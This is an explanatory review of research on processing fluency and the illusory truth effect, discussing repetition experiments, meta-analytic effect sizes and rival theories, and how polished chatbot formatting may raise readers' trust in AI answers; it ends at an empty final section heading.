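# Processing fluency, the illusory truth effect and trust in polished AI text

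## Ease, familiarity and judged truth: the basic ideas

Processing fluency is the felt ease with which a person perceives, reads or understands something. People tend to rate a statement as more true when it is easy to process, and also when they have met it before. Psychologists call the second tendency the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s. Both findings now come up in discussions of AI chatbots. Chatbot answers are usually well worded and neatly laid out, and that may lead people to trust them more than they should.

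Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a capybara is. One version of the answer reads:

> capybara = big animal from S. America, near water mostly, its grass and water plants it eats, goes about in groups, largest of the marsupials

Another version reads:

> **The capybara** is a big South American animal and the largest of the marsupials.
> - **Habitat:** mostly near water
> - **Diet:** grass and water plants
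> - **Social life:** lives in groups

The two versions make the same claims, including the same error. The capybara is actually a rodent, and the largest marsupial is the red kangaroo. The second version offers no extra evidence, but a reader might still believe it more, perhaps because it is quicker to read, resembles an encyclopedia entry, or makes its author seem careful and sure. These are different psychological processes, and comparing the two versions is not enough to tell them apart.

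AI answers usually look like the second version because of how developers train the language models behind chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Raters can see at a glance that an answer is clear and tidy, but checking its facts takes longer, so this training favours polish as well as accuracy.

### Kinds of ease

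Polished text is grammatical, well organised and visually structured, whether or not it is correct. Fluency is the ease a reader feels when processing it. The two usually go together, but Schwarz and colleagues (2021) list many influences on ease that depend on the reader, including native language, prior knowledge, lack of sleep and doing two things at once. Someone new to tax law can struggle with a well-organised answer about it yet easily read an ungrammatical note from a close colleague.

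Perceptual fluency is ease that comes from physical presentation, such as the contrast between print and background, the typeface, the legibility of handwriting or the sound quality of a recording. Conceptual fluency comes from meaning. A claim is easier to take in when it fits its context or when the reader already has the relevant knowledge in mind. Linguistic fluency comes from wording, such as short words, simple syntax or rhyme. Schwarz and colleagues classify the complexity of a message as conceptual, but wording deserves its own category because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing its claim. The bullet points in the capybara answer probably help both perceptually and conceptually, since they separate the facts on the screen and their labels prepare the reader for what each line is about.

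All these sources produce much the same feeling, and people notice the feeling more readily than its origin. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes how people expected an exercise routine to be harder when its instructions were in a hard-to-read typeface. They mistook the difficulty of reading the instructions for the difficulty of doing the exercise.

### What ease is not

Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, with or without remembering where. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* gives the psychologist Mandler's example of someone who sees the town butcher on a bus and finds the face strikingly familiar but cannot place it. Familiar things are easier to process, so familiarity and ease tend to occur together, but ease from another source can be mistaken for familiarity. Schwarz and colleagues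 describe experiments in which people "recognised" items they had never seen because the experimenters had displayed them more clearly or for longer. In the same way, a reader might feel that the polished capybara answer repeats something from a school textbook.

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson and colleagues (2021) treat familiarity and fluency as separate candidate mechanisms for the illusory truth effect. They note that the impression of having seen a statement before may matter more than actually having seen it.

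People can find a claim familiar without remembering its source, and so without remembering a reason to doubt it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Law in which participants saw marketing claims attributed either to a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or to an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later they judged the claims again, mixed with new ones and without any source. When they remembered the source, they rated claims from the trustworthy one higher. When they had forgotten it, they rated even the untrustworthy source's claims higher than new ones.

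Trust in a source can also affect judged truth, alongside ease. In their own experiments, Nadarevic and colleagues found that credible sources and repetition each raised truth ratings, and that the two effects added together. Someone who trusts a particular chatbot may therefore rate both capybara answers highly because of that trust rather than their polish.

Easy reading doesn't guarantee comprehension either. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although most of them can say, when asked directly, that the Ark was Noah's. The question reads smoothly because Moses fits a biblical setting, so people miss the wrong name. Schwarz reports an experiment in which Song and Schwarz put this question to people in either a clear black typeface or a grey script typeface. Although they had warned everyone that some questions might have no correct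 answer, 88% missed the error in the clear typeface, against 52% in the difficult one. That is a very large effect for a typeface, and a single experiment is weak evidence for its size. But the error itself is enough to show that people can read a sentence easily without checking what it says.

The confidence a text expresses is also distinct from how easy it is to read. "It is unlikely that the capybara is a marsupial" is an easy sentence that expresses doubt, and a tangled sentence can express complete certainty. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, class phrases such as "it is unlikely that" as veracity cues, which mark a particular claim as true or false, and keep them apart from repetition in their analysis. If an editor tidies an AI answer and also deletes "I think", any rise in trust could come from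 either change.

### The two-phase experiment

Most of what psychologists know about familiarity and judged truth comes from one experimental design. Its background is a wartime survey of rumours by Allport and Lepkin (1945). According to Schwarz, they found that the best predictor of whether people believed a rumour was how many times they had heard it. The survey could not show whether repetition caused belief, since believable rumours may be repeated more often.

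Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) tested this in the laboratory in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants came to three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged 60 statements, giving a higher rating the surer they were that a statement was true. The topics included politics, sports and the arts. All the statements were plausible, but few college students would have known which ones were correct. One of the true statements was "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". The capybara error was one of the false ones, according to Hassan and Barber (2021) in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

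Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others were not. Whether the statements were true or false, ratings rose for the repeated ones and stayed level for the rest. Looking up the answers between sessions would not explain this pattern, because it would have made participants surer of the true statements and less sure of the false ones. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have encountered it.

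Their participants judged truth from the first session onwards. Later researchers mostly separate the first meeting from the judgment. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, describe the usual procedure:

1. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements, rate how interesting they are or sort them into categories.
2. An interval follows, lasting anything from a few minutes to several weeks. (Zajdler and Schnuerch count it as a phase of its own; other researchers speak of two phases.)
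3. In the judgment phase, participants rate the truth of a mixed list, half of it old statements and half new.

The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers usually choose statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, and they often test this beforehand.

In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants saw 50 trivia statements in an online session, between one and nine times each, and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The experimenters rotated the statements, so that a statement that was old for some participants was new for others. Otherwise, the old statements might have been rated higher just because they were more plausible. The 51 people in the final sample gave the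 old statements an average of 4.49 and the new ones 3.76, a difference of 0.73 points. All the statements were true, so the experiment cannot show whether people became worse at spotting errors.

Studies use different scales, and a difference of 0.73 points on a six-point scale cannot be compared directly with a difference on a 100-point scale. Researchers therefore convert results into an effect size such as g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, Ye and colleagues' overall estimate for repetition, g = 0.37, would equal about seven points.

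A truth rating is also not quite the same as a belief. *Illusory implications* describes two possibilities. People may come to believe what they read merely by entertaining it, or the ease of a second reading may raise their rating without changing what they believe about the world.

Repetition gives a reader earlier exposure to a statement without changing its form, while polish changes only the form. Someone reading about capybaras for the first time has no earlier exposure that could produce the illusory truth effect. The two-phase experiment therefore bears on polished answers only indirectly, through the idea that repetition raises judged truth by making a statement easier to process. This is the leading explanation of the effect, though it has rivals.

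### Higher ratings and worse judgment

Suppose readers rate the accuracy of plain answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and give correct answers an average of 80 and wrong ones an average of 60. Now suppose polish adds 10 points to both. Belief in errors has risen from 60 to 70, but the gap between correct and wrong answers is still 20 points. Readers have become more generous, and they separate good answers from bad ones exactly as well as before. How well ratings separate correct from incorrect statements is called discrimination, and polish could affect it in other ways too:

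| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Polish adds 10 to both | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Polish adds 10 to wrong answers only | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Polish adds 10 to correct answers and 5 to wrong ones | 90 | 65 | 25 |

In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend the gap as the main measure in misinformation research. They call it discernment and compute it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. A researcher who looked only at wrong answers would see the same 10-point rise in the second and third rows and miss that discrimination had halved in one of them. Guay and colleagues also advise looking at the two averages separately afterwards, because very different changes can produce the same gap.

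A general rise in ratings can be harmful even if the gap between right and wrong answers stays the same. If polish raises the average wrong answer from 60 to 70, a reader who acts on any answer rated above 65 will now act on that one. The reader could correct for this by raising the threshold to 75, but only if they knew that polish had added 10 points.

Many experiments ask only for a "true" or "false" response. Discrimination is then the share of true statements people accept minus the share of false statements they accept. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, compare two accounts of how repetition affects discrimination. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, and F the probability that a person relies on a cue such as ease and answers "true" whether or not the statement is true. If people consult their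 knowledge first and use the cue only when they find none, discrimination equals K, whatever the value of F. If they use the cue first, discrimination falls to (1 − F) × K. With K at 0.4, an increase in F from 0 to 0.25 would leave discrimination at 40 percentage points on the first account and reduce it to 30 on the second.

Schmidt and Heck's three experiments tend to support the second account, although the first is still possible if people know different amounts about true and false statements. Ye and colleagues pooled many studies and found no reliable difference between the effects of repetition on true and false statements, which looks more like a general rise in judged truth. The two results may be compatible, because most of the pooled studies use statements that hardly anyone knows. K is then close to zero, and repetition can do little to reduce people's ability to tell true statements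 from false ones.

Inflation, as applied to AI answers, is a rise in judged accuracy caused by an answer's form while its correctness stays the same. It can affect both correct and wrong answers, with or without a loss of discrimination. A high rating alone does not show inflation. Readers who give the polished capybara answer 70 out of 100 may be giving fair credit for its correct claims, trusting the chatbot, or rating every answer leniently. Even if readers rated a set of answers at 85 on average and only 70% were correct, the ratings would be too high, but the cause could still be any of these. To show inflation, a researcher has to keep the claims the same, vary the form, and randomly assign readers to the two versions. If the plain capybara answer then gets 60, form accounts for the 10-point difference.

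## How much repetition raises belief, and where it stops

Researchers have measured the effect of repetition far more often than the effect of polish, so its size is a useful yardstick for how far a cue that carries no evidence can move a truth rating. The largest meta-analysis, by Ye and colleagues, pools 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. The average effect is g = 0.37 (95% CI 0.30 to 0.44). This is the effect of a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed a statement several times before the judgment.

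### How solid the average is

The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. Small studies give noisy results, and if researchers publish mainly the significant ones, the published small studies will overstate the effect. An earlier review had given reason to suspect this bias, finding that 96% of studies of the illusory truth effect reported significant results. When Ye and colleagues plotted each effect against its precision, the imprecise effects tended to be large, with few null or negative ones to balance them.

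Their correction is called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). It fits this equation to the results:

> expected effect = a + b × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how imprecise a result is. The value of a is the effect expected from a study so large that its standard error is zero, and b is positive if small studies overstate the effect. If a is 0.37 and b is 4, the expected effect is 0.53 in a small study with a standard error of 0.2 and 0.38 in a large one with a standard error of 0.05. Ye and colleagues warn that the method becomes less accurate when the true effect varies a lot from study to study, as it does here.

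They also had to assume values for missing statistics. Calculating g for this design requires the correlation between people's ratings of old and new statements, which was missing for 282 of the 366 effects. Standard deviations were missing for 136. The average g ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the values they assumed.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the effects in different experiments vary much more widely than that. The variances Ye and colleagues estimate imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.5 and 1.25, and about one in five is below zero. Some of that spread comes from experiments that told people a statement was false or asked them to judge its truth when they first saw it, both of which shrink the effect. All the design differences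 that Ye and colleagues coded account for only 37% of the variance between studies.

They rated 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias and had some concerns about the other 139, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans before collecting data. The two groups did not differ reliably in effect size. But the estimated difference was 0.12, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.26, so the true difference could still be large relative to the average effect of 0.37.

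Before this, the standard reference was a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), which covered 51 studies published up to 2006. It found an effect of 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Ye and colleagues excluded the second method, so their 0.37 should be compared with 0.53. On the 100-point scale used earlier, 0.53 would be nearly 11 points instead of seven. The new estimate includes a correction that lowers it, and the newer studies use a wider range of material, so the difference does not mean that people have become harder to influence.

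### Headlines, falsehoods and rewording

Ye and colleagues also give separate averages for different kinds of experiment:

| Type of statement or condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
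| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Judged immediately | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Judged within a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Judged after two days to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Judged after more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Repeated in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

The last column gives the number of effect sizes, and one study can supply several, so some of these rows are based on very few studies. The averages are also not adjusted for other differences between the experiments. Studies of headlines, for example, may differ from studies of trivia in their delays and instructions as well as their content.

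The gap between trivia and headlines remains statistically significant after adjustment for such differences, though narrowly (p = 0.038). Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers pick trivia that people find neither likely nor unlikely, but they have not always picked headlines that way. A social media format may also put readers on their guard. Either way, 0.41 is probably too high for claims that people already have a view about.

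Sixteen effect sizes are too few to show that a paraphrase raises belief more than an exact repeat, and the adjusted comparison finds no reliable difference. But they do suggest that repetition can raise belief even when the wording changes. *Illusory implications* describes an experiment by Silva and colleagues in which ratings rose even for paraphrases that shared little wording with the original. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets the same claim in new words could therefore be influenced by repetition as well as by polish.

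### The second meeting counts most

Hassan and Barber's overall difference of 0.73 points combined statements that people had seen once with statements they had seen up to nine times. A second experiment, with 57 people, went up to 27 exposures. These are the average truth ratings a week later, on the scale from 1 to 6:

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
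| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points to the average rating, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of exposures (plus one, because zero has no logarithm) adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47, but the ratings flatten out sooner than a logarithmic curve would. Going from zero exposures to 27 takes nearly five doublings, and if each had added 0.62 points, the average would have exceeded the top of the scale. Ratings did not rise significantly beyond nine exposures in either experiment.

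All the exposures took place in one session of about an hour, which is not how people usually encounter repeated claims. Hassan and Barber suspect that exposures spread over time would have a larger effect. Repetition can also backfire when it looks deliberate. They describe a study in which Koch and Zerback placed the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty in a newspaper interview between one and seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which in turn lowered belief.

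### A month later

The averages for different delays show no clear trend, and Dechêne and colleagues found none either. But those comparisons are between studies that used different people, statements and tasks. Earlier experiments that directly varied the delay gave conflicting results. One found no effect after ten minutes and a moderate one after a week, while another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

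The best evidence comes from *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study whose plans were reviewed before any data were collected. It analysed data from 567 British adults, who first sorted 64 unfamiliar statements by topic, such as geography or sport. They then rated the truth of 16 of those statements and 16 new ones immediately, and a different 16 of each after a day, a week and a month. On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements scored 0.68 higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements barely changed, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated ones fell.

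The effect of a single exposure therefore shrinks by over two-fifths within a day and by about four-fifths within a month. The rate of decline probably depends on what people do with the statements when they first see them. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, people still rated statements they had seen once as 0.5 to 0.6 points truer than new ones after a week, on a shorter scale. Those participants had first rated how interesting the statements were, which may leave a stronger memory than sorting them by topic.

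### Claims nobody believes

It was unclear for some time whether repetition raises belief in a claim such as "The Earth is a perfect square". In an early experiment, people rated that claim as equally false whether or not they had seen it before.

That result might reflect the rating scale more than belief. Suppose that confidence in a claim varies continuously, that repetition always adds 0.5, and that a person ticks "definitely false" whenever confidence is below −2. A claim that starts at −4 rises to −3.5 but keeps the same rating, while a claim that starts at −0.2 rises to 0.3 and may well get a higher one.

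The psychologists Lisa Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested this idea with computer simulations and a study in which 503 people judged 80 statements from across the whole range of plausibility (*I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True*, Scientific American). *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) reports that the visible effect was smallest for very implausible and very plausible statements. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook still concluded that repetition shifts belief in all statements equally, and that the shift is harder to see near the ends of the scale.

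A more sensitive measure does detect a small effect. Lacassagne, Bena and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, showed people highly implausible statements five times and then used a 100-point scale. Repeated statements got slightly higher ratings than new ones, but all the ratings stayed below the midpoint, so repetition did not make people accept the claims. About half the participants showed no effect or a reversed one.

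Conspiracy theories are a more realistic test. In an earlier study, Béna and colleagues found that repetition had about four times as large an effect for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired 36 conspiracy claims with 36 false trivia statements that people rated equally plausible. Among 296 American adults, repetition raised ratings of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and ratings of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

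Bowes and Fazio conclude that the effect is similar for both. Their main test found no significant difference (p = 0.061), but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. A second analysis, which accounted for differences between individual statements, did find a significant difference (p = 0.044). The data are compatible with equal effects and also with an effect nearly twice as large for trivia. The study provides fairly good evidence that much of the earlier fourfold gap came from plausibility. Low plausibility could also help explain why headlines respond less than trivia.

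Ratings alone can't show whether repetition raises underlying confidence in implausible claims as much as in plausible ones, because the answer depends on an assumption about how confidence turns into ratings. For most practical purposes the rating matters more than the underlying confidence, because a reader who goes from certain that a claim is false to slightly less certain will probably act the same way as before.

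### Who is affected

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, 85% of participants gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones. Some of the other 15% may have shown no such effect only by chance, because of which statements they happened to see. Researchers have to test the same people repeatedly to distinguish immunity from chance.

De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, measured the effect of repetition on belief in 113 people in Belgium and 430 in Britain. Each experiment had five sessions over 33 days, and together they produced 108,600 truth judgments, 200 per person. People who showed a large effect in one session tended to show it in the others. According to the paper's revised version, many participants had stable effects that were small or close to zero, and relatively few had large ones. An average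 effect of 0.37 may therefore describe rather few people well.

Researchers have disagreed about whether anyone consistently trusts repeated statements less. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, examined eight data sets and reported a minority who did. De Keersmaecker and colleagues found no evidence of such people. Schnuerch now seems to agree with them, since Zajdler and Schnuerch treat it as reasonable to assume that repetition either raises a person's belief or has no effect.

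It has been harder to find out what kind of person is susceptible. Some studies link the effect to traits such as a preference for careful deliberation, and others find no link. Zajdler and Schnuerch blame part of this on imprecise measurement. They reanalysed 32 studies and estimated how reliable each one was, meaning how closely people's scores would agree if the same people took the same experiment twice:

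> reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Here L is the number of old statements each person judges, which equals the number of new ones, and γ compares the true differences between people with the random variation in one person's answers. The median γ was 0.41, which gives a reliability of 0.63 with 20 old and 20 new statements, and 0.89 with 100 of each. The median study had an expected reliability of 0.62. Even if the researchers measured some other trait perfectly, its true correlation of 0.30 with the effect would appear as about 0.24, which a small study could easily miss. De Keersmaecker and colleagues collected far more judgments per person than usual and found one modest predictor, which they call Preference for Fluency.

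### Ratings and beliefs

Repetition could still change ratings without changing beliefs, an objection Mikell and Powell (2022) raise in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* Someone reads a false claim and stores a trace of it, but draws no conclusions from it. When an experimenter shows the claim again and asks for a rating, it feels familiar, so the person rates it as more true. If that is all that happens, the first reading has almost no consequences until the person meets the claim again and has to judge it.

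Beliefs, by contrast, support other beliefs. Mikell and Powell therefore wrote 24 pairs of statements, each with a false premise and a second statement that the premise bears on. One premise was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". It implies that the second statement, "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003", is false, although it is true. Other premises implied that a false statement was true. Participants read some of the premises and later judged the second statements, which they had not seen before.

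The conflicting pairs matter most because they help separate inference from ease of processing. Reading about astronauts might make any later statement about space easier to process, and so raise its rating. But that ease would probably not lower the rating of the Columbia statement, so a lower rating suggests that the person has drawn an inference from the premise.

*Illusory implications* reports three preregistered experiments of this kind. In each, ratings tended to move in the direction the premise implied, whether up or down. The first experiment estimated this effect at 0.17 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.34. The same model estimated an effect of 0.53 for participants who were told the premises were facts. Reading a premise in a true-or-false quiz therefore had about a third of the effect of being told it was true.

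The participants in that experiment had judged the premises when they first saw them, so they might have been trying to stay consistent with their own answers. In the second experiment, participants instead rated how interesting the premises were, and the effect rose to 0.38. The third experiment made the context as clear as possible by asking people which of two statements the average person would find more believable and reminding them each time that either could be false. The effect fell to 0.14, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. Excluding everyone who had suspicions about the study's purpose hardly changed the effect, but a simpler analysis that sorted answers into "true" and "false" gave an interval that included zero.

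*Illusory implications* also describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom that points to the same conclusion. People responded faster to statements that contradicted something they had read earlier than to new statements, yet they rated the contradictions as less true. If ease alone had driven the ratings, the contradictions would have been rated as more true. However, nobody had warned the participants that the first set of statements might contain falsehoods, so they may have had good reason to believe what they read.

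Exposure to a statement therefore affects what people conclude about other matters, and the objection is too strong if it says that only the statement's own rating changes. Whether people fully believe the statement is less clear. The participants knew little about the history in question, and someone who is guessing may use a half-remembered sentence as a hint without being convinced of it. The effect was also small when people were constantly reminded that the statements could be false. The experiments measured it within a single session, and none tested whether anyone would act on the claim.

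## Why ease of processing is taken as a sign of truth

Most psychologists think that repetition and clear print raise judged truth by making a claim easier to process. That still leaves open why ease should count in a claim's favour, and whether ease is the cause or only accompanies it. Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations:

| Explanation | How repetition raises judged truth | What should follow |
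|---|---|---|
| Learned cue | The claim reads more easily, and people have learned that easy claims are usually true | People with the opposite experience should trust easy claims less |
| Referential theory | The ideas in the claim become better connected in memory | Contradictions of the claim should seem less true |
| Familiarity | People feel they know the claim but forget where they met it | Claims that people wrongly think they have met should gain too |
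| Belief by default | People believed the claim when they first read it | Whatever the claim implies should seem truer, and ease should not matter |
| Positive feeling | Easy reading is pleasant, and people take the pleasure as a sign of truth | Repetition should raise favourable judgments but not unfavourable ones |

More than one of these could be right. An experiment can show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it plays no part.

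### A cue that people learn

People can't perceive truth directly, so they infer it from things they can perceive, which psychologists call cues. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that ease of processing is one such cue. In everyday life, true claims tend to be easier to process. People learn this connection and then use ease to judge claims they know nothing about.

If people have learned to associate ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) gives the example of experienced readers of murder mysteries, who know that the easy and obvious solution is wrong, and describes how Unkelbach tested the idea. Participants first judged statements that they knew to be true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold.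 One group saw all the true statements in high colour contrast and all the false ones in low contrast, and the other group saw the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure statements, such as ones about how cactuses reproduce. The first group accepted high-contrast statements more often, as people normally do, and the second group accepted low-contrast ones more often. People who had learned that clear print went with falsehood also judged repeated statements less true than new ones.

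Two later experiments reproduced only part of this. In the first, 45 students learned that easy statements were false, with high-contrast statements as the easy ones for some students and repeated statements for others. Training with contrast reversed the effect of contrast, but students trained with repetition still favoured repeated statements. In the second, 53 students trained with contrast and then judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. The effect of contrast followed the training, but repetition still raised judged truth, and did so more strongly in the group that had learned to distrust high-contrast statements.

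These experiments are small, but they suggest that people can quickly learn to reinterpret clear print, and that the link between repetition and truth is harder to change. This may be because a lifetime of experience supports the link with repetition. Repetition also makes statements familiar as well as easy to process, and people may have kept treating familiarity as a sign of truth after they learned to reinterpret ease. In the second experiment, students accepted 65% of the statements they thought they had seen before and 46% of those they thought were new, whichever training they had received. Or training may not change the original association at all, and people may just learn which answers are correct in that experiment.

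Other work also suggests that ease does not have a fixed meaning. Unkelbach and Stahl concluded in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret this ease. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments by Skurnik and colleagues in which people who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood.

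The learned-cue explanation also assumes that true claims feel easier to process than false ones. Five experiments, with 712 participants in total, tested this. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones, and correct sums as easier to read than incorrect ones. They also found correct sums easier to listen to. In a further experiment, the difference did not depend on how familiar the statements were.

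However, when people did not know whether a statement was true, true statements felt no easier to read than false ones. Ease therefore followed what people already believed, whether or not it was correct. People can learn from this real pattern, but they then apply it to unfamiliar claims, where it doesn't hold, at least for ease of reading. The experiments also do not show that people came to trust ease this way.

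### Ideas that fit together

In their referential theory, Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017 that each part of a claim calls up related memories, which they call references. The more references there are, and the better they fit together, the easier the claim is to process and the truer it seems. Reading a claim once links its parts in memory, so a second reading calls up more references, and they fit together better.

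*The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) illustrates this with the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. Someone who is unsure may still know that condors are huge and that California has large birds of prey, and both facts fit the claim. If the claim names a "California sparrow hawk" instead, every part still brings something to mind, but people don't think of sparrow hawks as large. According to the theory, then, a claim can feel true on first reading because it fits related facts the reader knows, even if those facts don't show whether it is true.

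It also implies that repetition should have little effect when people have almost no relevant memories. *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling* (Ozubko and Fugelsang, 2010) cites a study by Arkes and colleagues that found no effect of repetition in fields participants said they knew little about. But a little preparation seems to be enough. In an experiment Schwarz describes, people who had merely come across the topic of a hen's body temperature were later more likely to accept a specific figure for it.

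The strongest support for Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory comes from their own experiment, in which people answered contradictions of earlier statements faster but rated them less true. Ease of processing alone can't explain the lower ratings, but the theory can, because a contradiction brings the earlier statement to mind and conflicts with it.

Evidence about confidence is less decisive. Stump, Voss and Rummel analysed judgments from 247 people, who also rated their confidence in each answer on a six-point scale. After ten minutes, people were 0.62 to 0.75 points more confident about repeated statements than about new ones, depending on the data set. After a week, the difference was 0.15 to 0.30 points. At ten minutes, repetition raised confidence even when people judged the statement false. Either better-connected memories or a simple feeling of ease could produce this pattern.

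Referential theory is compatible with the learned-cue explanation. Hassan and Barber use the theory to explain why repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people could then use that ease as a cue to truth. Clearer print adds no links between ideas, so the theory cannot explain the effects of print without also assuming that people take ease as a sign of truth.

### Familiar claims with forgotten sources

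Begg, Anas and Farinacci showed in 1992 that repetition can make a claim more believable even when people have good reason to reject it. As Reber and Unkelbach describe the experiment, participants got half of the statements from a man and half from a woman, and learned that all of one person's statements were false. Later they were more likely to accept that person's statements than new ones. If they had remembered the source, they would have known to reject them.

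Begg and colleagues took this as evidence that ease affects judged truth, but it can be explained equally well by people finding a statement familiar and forgetting where they met it, as can the results for Law's marketing claims. Ozubko and Fugelsang report more direct evidence from a 1979 study by Bacon, in which people rated statements and also said whether they had seen them before. They gave higher truth ratings to statements they thought were repeats, whether or not they were. This is only a correlation, though, and people may be more inclined to think they have seen a statement before when it already sounds right.

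Ease and familiarity are hard to separate because ease can create a false sense of familiarity. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which people read real words, pronounceable made-up words such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. Real words were the easiest to process, but people most often wrongly remembered seeing the pronounceable made-up ones. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when an unknown word reads smoothly, they seem to explain the surprising ease by concluding that they have seen the word before. Similarly, Hansen and colleagues found that easy-to-read print had a particularly strong effect on judgments of truth when it followed a run of statements that were harder to read.

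Reber and Unkelbach report that repetition makes statements seem truer even when people fail to recognise them. In those cases, people cannot be reasoning that they have heard the claim before and that it is therefore probably true. Changes in the effect over time do not show whether ease or familiarity is responsible because, as *The Trajectory of Truth* points out, both should fade as the delay grows.

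People may treat familiarity as evidence for a claim because it suggests that others believe it. Schwarz describes an experiment by Weaver and colleagues in which participants watched a group discussion and then estimated what percentage of people shared a certain opinion. The average estimate was 57% when one speaker gave the opinion once, 67% when one speaker gave it three times, and 72% when three speakers each gave it. Repetition by one speaker therefore raised the estimate two-thirds as much as agreement among three speakers.

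Recalling a claim may have an effect similar to reading it again. Ozubko and Fugelsang asked 257 people to judge conclusions in light of evidence that supported or contradicted them. People who had read the evidence once and had to recall it shifted their judgments further in the direction of the evidence than people who were reading it for the first time (a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, d = 0.74). Ozubko and Fugelsang suggest that recall makes information feel more familiar. Another possible explanation is that people working from memory had no text to examine for weaknesses.

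### Belief by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they consider, and that rejecting it takes a further step. On this view, someone who reads a false claim in an experiment initially accepts it and may never reject it. The claim would then seem true later because the person already believes it, not because it is easy to read.

The experiments with the astronaut premise fit the idea that a belief should have consequences. *Illusory implications* also describes an experiment in which Garcia-Marques and colleagues warned 58 people that half of the statements they would see were false, then asked them to rate how interesting the statements were. Unkelbach and Rom had given no such warning. Shortly afterwards, the participants rated contradictions of those statements as less true than new statements.

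These results are a problem for any explanation based on ease alone, but they don't establish Gilbert's account, because referential theory also predicts that contradictions lose credibility. If rejecting a claim is an effortful second step, as Gilbert proposes, distraction should leave people with more false beliefs. But in two experiments, people misremembered false-labeled statements as true whether or not they were distracted. Gilbert's account also cannot explain why a statement seems truer in clear print on first reading, since people entertain it equally when the print is hard to read.

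### A pleasant feeling

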